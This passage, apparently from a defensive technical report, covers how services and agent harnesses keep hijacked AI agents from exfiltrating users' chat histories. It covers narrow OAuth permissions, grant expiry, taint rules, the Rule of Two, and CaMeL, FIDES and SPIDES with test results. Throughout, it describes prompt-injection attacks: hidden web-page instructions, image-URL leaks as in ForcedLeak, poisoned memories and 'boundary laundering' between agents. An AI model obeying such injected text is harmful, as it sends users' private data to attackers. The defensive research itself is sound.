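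Volume limits slow down a theft. If a service lets an assistant read 20 past conversations a day before asking for approval, copying a user's history of 2,000 conversations without approval would take 100 days. Most questions about an old conversation need only a few results, so the user would seldom notice the limit except when asking for something like a summary of the whole year.

The service has to count conversations rather than calls, because a limit on calls is useless if one call returns everything. Even a well-designed limit doesn't protect a single sensitive item, since a thief looking for the conversation about a medical test may need only one of the 20. This kind of limit also suits an assistant's search tool better than an official export, which exists to deliver a complete copy. A gatekeeper could more easily defend a limit on repeated full copies, provided it kept sending new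 data as the data arrived.

### Permissions that state what the user meant

An OAuth scope is usually a short label, such as "read messages", that a service defines in advance. It works well for a fixed kind of access, but it normally doesn't specify which messages, from what period or for whose use. An agent that needs one conversation therefore gets permission to read every conversation.

In *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell added a way to specify such details. The application sends a structured list of what it wants instead of a label. Some fields are common to many services, including the type of data, the permitted actions and the particular item, and each service can add more. In one example, an application asks to read a person's 2018 tax declaration and keep access for 30 days. A payment example names the payee, and a health example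 names the practitioner, the organisation and the reason for the request.

A permission for a photo-printing service shows the difference. The broad version, in ordinary words, might be:

> Allow Holiday Prints to access your photos.

A narrow version might be:

> Send one copy of the photos you took between 1 and 14 August 2026 to your account at Holiday Prints. Leave out videos and location data. This permission ends when the copy arrives, or at midnight tonight if that comes first. Your browser assistant made this request.

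An agent hijacked next year could still use the broad permission to collect every photo in the account. The narrow permission covers two weeks of photos and will have expired by then. It also gives the user specific dates to check. Someone just back from holiday will know the right dates and may question the request if an attacker has changed them.

The server that asks for the user's consent records the details and either attaches them to the access token or makes them available on request. The server that holds the photos then checks each request against them. Under the standard, the first server must reject a request containing fields it doesn't recognise.

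Developers can still write a permission that grants more than it appears to. If one entry lists reading and writing as actions, and contacts and photos as data, it grants both actions on both types of data. An application that only needs to read contacts and add photos should send two entries. Lodderstedt and colleagues also warn that the permission details normally pass through the user's browser, where the user could alter them. A hijacked browser agent might be able to alter them too. Applications can prevent this by signing the request or sending it directly to the server.

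RFC 9396 supplies the format but doesn't define a permission for exporting personal data, so each service has to define its own. These differences create extra work for a company that collects data from several platforms. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard way for applications to look up what a service supports and find out which details are missing from a request. The RFC 9396 format also works with approval requests sent to a separate device, such as a phone, which could show the user the export's exact dates and recipient.

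Someone leaving a service may want to export everything, in which case limiting the data would defeat the purpose. The safeguards then have to be limits on the recipient and the expiry time. Under the draft guidelines, a gatekeeper should let users narrow an export by type and date but could not require them to.

#### One item or everything

A service can also let an agent fetch one item without letting it export the whole account. MCP makes this possible because a server can decide which scopes a call needs after examining its contents. A request for one message could succeed, while a request for all messages could return an error indicating that a wider scope is required. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposes a standard for checking a tool call's inputs against a policy before the tool runs.

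Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced this gradual approach to consent in November 2025. The approach has two weaknesses for exports. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a client should request at the start, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the minimum, but a careless developer might include the export scope. Permissions also accumulate, because a client that requests more scopes must include the ones it requested before. An assistant that once needed a full export would request that permission again the next time it needed an unrelated one.

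### How long a grant lasts

The length of a grant determines how much future data an attacker can collect. Suppose a hijacked agent obtains access for an attacker on 1 January, and the service sends no alert. The table shows how many days of new data the attacker can collect under different grants.

| Grant | User cancels at the first reminder | User never responds |
|---|---|---|
| Single use | 0 days | 0 days |
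| 12 months, first reminder after three months | 90 days | 365 days |
| Indefinite, with a reminder every three months | 90 days | No limit |
| Indefinite, without reminders | No reminder to act on | No limit |

For a user who responds to the first reminder, the 12-month limit makes no difference. It starts to matter when people ignore reminders. If a user has a chance q of ignoring each one, and the chances are independent, the expected exposure in months is:

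- 12-month grant: 3 × (1 + q + q² + q³)
- indefinite grant with reminders: 3 ÷ (1 − q)

A user who ignores half the reminders would be exposed for an average of 5.6 months under the 12-month grant and 6 months under the indefinite one. If the user ignores nine in ten, the averages rise to 10.3 and 30 months. A time limit thus mainly protects inattentive users, who are also the most likely to have missed the original mistake.

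An alert on the first day would help much more than a reminder in April. If the user read it and cancelled within a day, the exposure would fall from 90 days to one. The draft guidelines also require gatekeepers to let users switch reminders off, and a hijacked agent in a signed-in account might do so. Requiring a fresh login to change that setting would prevent that.

Limiting how long a grant lasts doesn't protect data that already exists. In each of these cases the attacker could copy the full history on 1 January. If the account were ten years old, another 90 days of access would add only about 2.5% to the number of days covered. A service therefore needs a date range to limit access to existing data, as well as an expiry date to limit access to data added later. A single-use grant doesn't prevent a second attempt, but the agent would have to get approval again.

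Short grants barely inconvenience users who want one copy, but they are a nuisance for a service that depends on regular updates, such as the child-safety app Helmit. Bitkom (2025), the German technology-industry association, argues that indefinite real-time access significantly increases the opportunities for data breaches. It wants users to choose between a single transfer, access for a fixed period and access until they withdraw it. The last option is hard to distinguish from an indefinite grant. The European Commission and EDPB already allow gatekeepers to offer extra options alongside indefinite access. Elsewhere in the draft, they let users grant an app one-time access to their location or photos, if the gatekeeper offers the same choice for its own services.

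### Logs and standards for agents

An export log can help someone discover a theft and work out what the attacker took, although it doesn't stop the theft. A useful entry would record the user, the agent, the permission it used, the data and the recipient. The user could then see that an assistant exported ten years of messages at 3 p.m. on a day when its only task was to summarise a web page. Logging takes no effort from users, but the log reveals what they do, so it needs protection.

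Services often cannot tell that an agent was involved. An agent in a signed-in browser sends requests from the user's own session, so the service may record them as the user's. An agent may instead have its own token, but *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications do not define one way to record who is acting for whom, and proposes a common one. Even an accurate log entry would look the same for a hijacked agent as for one following its user's wishes, so investigators would still need the agent's own record of what it had read.

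Several related proposals have been submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops OAuth. Most are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire unless renewed. In *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025) proposed that the consent request identify the particular agent and that the agent authenticate itself before receiving a token. According to WorkOS, the token would name the user, the application and the agent. The OAuth working group had not adopted the draft when it expired in February 2026.

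*OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) combines existing OAuth features into a set of rules for agents. An agent's token would work only at a particular service and only for software that holds a matching cryptographic key, so someone who stole the token alone, as the Drift thief did, could not use it. The key requirement wouldn't stop a hijacked agent, which already has the key. The profile also covers reducing an agent's authority as that authority passes between pieces of software, which would limit what a hijacked helper could reach.

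*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) adds evidence of the user's consent, so that a service could later check what the user agreed to. That evidence would be most useful if it included the details from a request in the RFC 9396 format, because proof that a user once clicked "allow" does little to show whether they wanted an export six months later.

MCP has moved faster than the IETF. Its July 2026 version strengthened the rules on authorisation, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced that support was rolling out across Claude products. A server must now accept only tokens issued for it, which prevents an agent's calendar token from giving access to an archive of messages. But authorisation itself remains optional, and *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, by the security vendor Tigera, points out that the specification still omits agent identity, authorisation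 of individual requests, delegation and audit.

The Model Context Protocol project has begun work on some of these gaps. Its June 2026 charter (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists separate scopes for individual tools and support for RFC 9396 as active projects. The project's authorisation interest group considers whether each proposal belongs in the main specification, an extension or another standards body. For now, a developer who wants an MCP server to handle a request for one message differently from a request for all of them has to write that rule for each server.

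## Safeguards inside the agent

If an assistant can already search a user's conversations or has already downloaded an archive of them, protecting that data requires limits on the agent itself. Developers can try to make the model less likely to follow injected instructions. They can also write rules into the harness, the ordinary software around the model, so that certain actions fail regardless of the model's output.

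Training, injection detectors and on-screen warnings make theft less likely. But *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on browser agents, notes that detection-based defences have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapt.

Many of these defences do not cover stored memories. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026), another account of the memory experiments described earlier, reports that software typically loads retrieved memories into the system prompt, which holds the developer's own instructions. Developers train models to trust the system prompt, and filters that inspect incoming web pages and emails do not check it.

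A rule in code works even if nobody recognises the attack. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* recommends assuming that an attacker, or a mistake by the model, can make an agent do anything its user could ask of it.

### Closing memory after reading untrusted content

One such rule denies access to memory in any session in which the agent has read a stranger's text. Much as in the Trojan Hippo experiments, the harness marks a session as tainted once the agent opens a web page or an email. It then blocks any call to search past chats, list memories or request an export. The mortgage page could still cause the model to search for the conversation about the medical test, but the harness would block the search.

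The rule works only if the memories are not already in the context window. Claude, for example, receives a summary of its user at the start of each new chat, so the harness would have to leave that summary out of any session that might read a web page, or close the outgoing channel once the page is open.

Some ordinary requests need both a web page and the user's old chats. A user might ask which of the mortgages on a page fits the budget they discussed last week. The harness could allow this by opening the page, then switching off every tool that can send data before searching the chats. The user would get an answer on the screen, but the agent could not email it or open another page in that session.

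Piet and colleagues tested bans on writing to memory and on sending email, but not on reading memory, so their results don't show how many useful tasks a ban on reading memory would break.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a more general version of the same idea. It recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
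- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate externally

This resembles the lethal trifecta, but property C also covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties and the agent cannot restart with an empty context window, Meta says a person should approve the agent's actions or developers should use another reliable check.

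Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. The last column of the table applies it to chat history.

| Property removed | Meta's email assistant | An assistant with chat history |
|---|---|---|
| A, untrustworthy inputs | Reads mail only from trusted senders | Searches old chats but opens no web pages or email |
| B, private data | Has no access to real private data | Browses the web without access to memory |
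| C, outside effects | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | Shows old chats on the screen but cannot send them |

An agent can change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, it starts with web access and no private data, then switches off communication before it accesses internal systems. The agent must not be able to switch communication back on, because it could then send out what it had just read.

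Persistent memory complicates the Rule of Two. Meta treats a fresh context window as a new session, but the harness may immediately load memories from an earlier session into it. If a malicious email planted one of those memories, the agent has property A again without opening anything in the new session. The harness therefore has to record which memories came from tainted sessions, as the provable defence in the Trojan Hippo experiments did.

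Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example if a user blindly confirms a warning. It also expects the rule to fit some popular uses poorly, such as background tasks where nobody is available to approve the agent's actions.

### Restrictions on outgoing addresses

Blocking all outgoing connections disables many useful tools, so companies often restrict where an agent can connect. Anthropic restricts Claude based on where a web address came from. Salesforce instead uses a list of approved destinations, which it began enforcing for its Agentforce agents after Noma Security reported ForcedLeak, the expired-domain flaw described earlier.

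ForcedLeak, a vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce, put customer records at risk and had a severity score of 9.4, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Injected text could make an agent put customers' email addresses in an image's URL, which sent the addresses to an attacker when the image loaded.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce began enforcing its "Trusted URLs" list on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. The news became public on 25 September. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that the control stops agents from generating or calling external addresses that administrators have not approved. They had to add every outside domain their agents needed to the list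 or risk disrupting the service.

The control depends on administrators to maintain the list. Someone whose agent has just stopped working has a reason to approve domains generously.

Even a well-kept list of approved addresses checks only where data is sent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent with permission to send email, which an attacker can use to send out sensitive data in a plausible message. The thefts through Anthropic's own file-upload service exploited a similar gap. Distinguishing a mortgage summary from a hospital letter sent to the same approved address requires a check that tracks the data.

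### Information-flow control in CaMeL and FIDES

Information-flow control provides such a check. The best-known design for agents is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. It never reads untrusted text.
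2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables.
3. If the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, such as a name in an email, a quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

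Separating the models prevents injected text from adding a step to the plan, but the text can still corrupt a value that the plan uses. If the plan is to email whoever organised a meeting, an attacker might get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. The tags show that the address came from an untrusted source, so a policy can block the agent from sending private data there.

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), applies the same principles to an agent that decides what to do one step at a time. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of permitted readers. Data derived from several sources is untrusted if any source is, and only people permitted to read every source may read it.

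Microsoft gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex the quarterly sales figures, and Marco has asked about them. A reply that draws on both emails has these permitted readers:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not on the resulting list, so the agent cannot send him the reply without approval. Nobody attacked the agent in this example, but the check still prevents an honest mistake.

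FIDES can enforce two policies. One allows a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced it, and the other allows data to go only to its permitted readers. To keep the agent useful, FIDES hides untrusted text behind a variable name, which the agent can pass to other tools without reading the contents. The agent can reveal the text if it needs to, but doing so makes the session untrusted.

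A middle course is to have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about the text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer is too short to carry an instruction, so a policy can let the agent act on it.

#### Test results and lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. An ordinary agent allowed 152 successful attacks. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks switched off and none with them on. The table shows how the checks affected performance when there was no attack, measured by the percentage of tasks each agent completed. The last column is an unweighted average.

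| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

Hiding untrusted text recovered only part of the loss. In the banking and Slack settings, more than 40% of tasks required the agent to choose its actions after reading the data. An agent told to follow the payment instructions in a file has to let the file influence a payment, which the policy forbids. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering, raised the completion rate for travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

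#### The limits of the guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove their guarantee only for direct flows of private data. Someone who can see which tools an agent calls, and in what order, might still infer a little about what it read. The guarantee also does not cover the quality of the result. An injected email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent would deliver to the right person.

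The guarantee also assumes that the labels are correct and that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adds that neither CaMeL nor FIDES provides a sound guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary code. *Operationalizing CaMeL* attributes part of CaMeL's difficulty to Python, because features such as error handling make it hard to prove how information moves through a program.

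### A worked transfer of a chat history

Suppose a user tells the mortgage assistant, "Move my chat history to my account at Assistant B." The table applies Costa and colleagues' design to this transfer. They did not test a bulk export, but they work through a similar request to forward emails to a named person. The "planner" is the model that chooses the next action.

| Step | What the planner sees | Label |
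|---|---|---|
| 1. The user makes the request | The full request, including the recipient | Trusted |
| 2. The harness finds the user's account at Assistant B among their saved connections | The account's name | Trusted |
| 3. The export tool returns the history | A variable name, "history_1" | Untrusted; only the user may read it |
| 4. The planner calls the transfer tool | The account from step 2 and "history_1" | Trusted recipient, untrusted contents |
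| 5. The harness checks the call | Permission or a refusal | |

The user's instruction fixes the recipient in steps 1 and 2, before the agent has retrieved any old conversations. Suppose one of those conversations quotes the mortgage page, including hidden instructions for agents to send the history somewhere else. The planner never reads "history_1", which contains those instructions, so they can't affect which tool it calls or which account it names. The transfer tool still copies them to Assistant B with the rest of the history.

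In step 5, the policy requires a trusted recipient but accepts untrusted contents. It must also handle the readers label, which doesn't include Assistant B. It could treat the user's request as permission to share the data, since nothing untrusted influenced the decision. A stricter policy would ask the user to confirm the recipient once.

Small changes to the request can make it harder to handle:

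- **"Leave out anything about my health."** A model now has to read the history, so the planner gives "history_1" to the quarantined model and receives "history_2". Injected text might trick the quarantined model into leaving the medical test in, but the result would still go to the user's own account.
- **"Read through it and decide what's worth moving."** If the planner reads the history itself, the session becomes untrusted. The harness should then block the transfer or ask the user to approve it, even if the planner still names the right account.
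- **"Use the assistant my sister recommended by email."** The recipient's name now comes from an email, which the harness treats as untrusted. The user has to confirm it.

The agent would have the same problem if it searched the web for Assistant B's upload address, because an attacker might control a search result. A saved connection avoids this, and a vetted list such as the Data Trust Registry could too. The label also has to cover anything that gives access to the archive. If the export tool returns a pre-authenticated link, the harness must treat the link as no less private than the history.

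### Labels lost between agents

The transfer can still cause harm after the history arrives. If the user pastes a list of memories into the new assistant, any injected sentence in that list becomes part of the user's message, and a system that treats user messages as trusted will treat that sentence as trusted too.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, demonstrated a similar failure between agents that each used CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database, then asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications over Slack. The coordinator got the applications from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent.

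The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent sent the summary to the colleague and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They prove that any hierarchy of two or more such agents is vulnerable to it if a tool returns untrusted data and agents can freely pass results to one another.

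Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Data keeps its tags when it moves to another agent. The researchers tested five models on 949 attack cases each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

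Two companies would need a common format to preserve labels when data moves between them. Microsoft has built a prototype that puts labels in the metadata of calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When this feature is on, GitHub's MCP server labels content from public code repositories as public and untrusted. An export tool could label an old conversation in the same way. Microsoft plans to develop a proposal with the MCP community, but the labels are not yet part of the standard.

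### Newer designs for plans and browsers

CaMeL checks each tool call when it is made, so it may discover a problem only after part of the plan has run. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before calling any tool. It converts the plan into a map of possible states and tests rules about their order. For an export, a rule could forbid any transfer until the user has confirmed the recipient. If the plan breaks a rule, the planner gets an example of the violation and can try to fix the plan. Checking first is useful for exports because nobody can reliably recall data that has already left. However, CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

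Browsers present another difficulty because CaMeL and FIDES rely on tools with predictable effects, whereas a click can open a menu or delete an account. A single shopping page can also contain the shop's own text, a stranger's review and the user's saved card. SPIDES, by Zverev and colleagues, relies on website operators to label each part of a page by how trustworthy it is and who may read it. The harness hides untrusted and private parts until the agent needs them, and checks the labels before clicks and other actions.

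The researchers tested SPIDES on 28 simulated websites with 56 ordinary tasks, 56 attacks and five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls the output of any model that has read the attacker's text. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while between 53% and 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, a rival defence that asks for approval when data moves between sites. The SPIDES result does not depend on how persuasive the attacker is, so it is more informative than success rates from a fixed set of injections.

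SPIDES depends on its labels. The user chooses which sites to trust, and any unlabelled part of a trusted site counts as trusted and public. A trusted shop that forgot to label its customer reviews would let strangers' text influence purchases. SPIDES also identifies recipients by website, so it can't always distinguish the user's account at Assistant B from an attacker's account there.

### Broken tasks and frequent approvals

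These designs break fewer tasks when the model is stronger. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran 112 industrial tasks without any attacks. Using CaMeL for each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate for those two by less than one further point. SPIDES completed between 67% and 86% of its ordinary tasks, depending on the model.

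Even with better models, a request that lets an untrusted email determine the recipient will always need a person's decision or a weaker rule. Information-flow control suits chat-history transfers unusually well because the user normally knows the destination and the agent doesn't have to read the contents.

SPIDES achieved its completion rates partly by asking the user for approval, an average of 1.84 times per completed task. Someone who gave it 20 such tasks a day would see about 37 requests, enough to make confirmation fatigue a serious concern. Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal user who always recognises an unsafe request. If real users approve unsafe requests without reading them, SPIDES will carry out actions it had correctly stopped.

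Labels can at least make the requests more informative. Microsoft suggests showing where the untrusted data came from, or who would gain access to private data. A system can also refuse outright when no legitimate task needs an exception.

### What companies now offer

OpenAI's strictest option, Lockdown Mode, closes outgoing channels. OpenAI announced it on 13 February 2026 (eWeek, *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection*, 2026) and began extending it to personal accounts in June (Chowdhry, *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page, it limits browsing to cached pages and disables agent mode, deep research and file downloads. On personal accounts, it also blocks live access to outside services where that access conflicts with its protections.

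Lockdown Mode leaves memory unchanged, so a hijacked ChatGPT could still retrieve an old conversation, but would have fewer ways to send it anywhere. The setting is optional, users can turn it off for a single chat, and it doesn't restrict network access in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI says the setting does not eliminate the risk of exfiltration, for example through connected apps. OpenAI also introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for some features, which warn users but do not block anything.

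Google combines fixed rules with a second model in Chrome's auto browse feature. The second model, called the "User Alignment Critic" and partly inspired by CaMeL, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only a description of the action, so text on a web page is less able to influence it. It is still a model and could misjudge an action. Google also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task. TechRadar's *Google adds prompt injection defenses to Chrome* reports that the agent logs its activity and asks for approval before it opens sensitive sites. This approval step would protect an export page only if Google classed the page as sensitive.

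Microsoft announced in May 2026 that its Agent Framework includes FIDES as an experimental feature (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*). Developers label their data sources and specify what each tool may accept. When an action breaks a policy, the software blocks it or asks a person to approve it. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its results as trusted and public, so an unlabelled memory search could expose private conversations. GitHub's Copilot command-line tool has similar experimental support, but only for some tools.

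Anthropic's documented restrictions are narrower. For example, it has a rule on web addresses, and searches of past chats leave out those that used linked financial accounts. Anthropic could make searches leave out all past chats whenever Claude has read a stranger's web page, but Claude would then have to refuse requests like the one about last week's mortgage budget.
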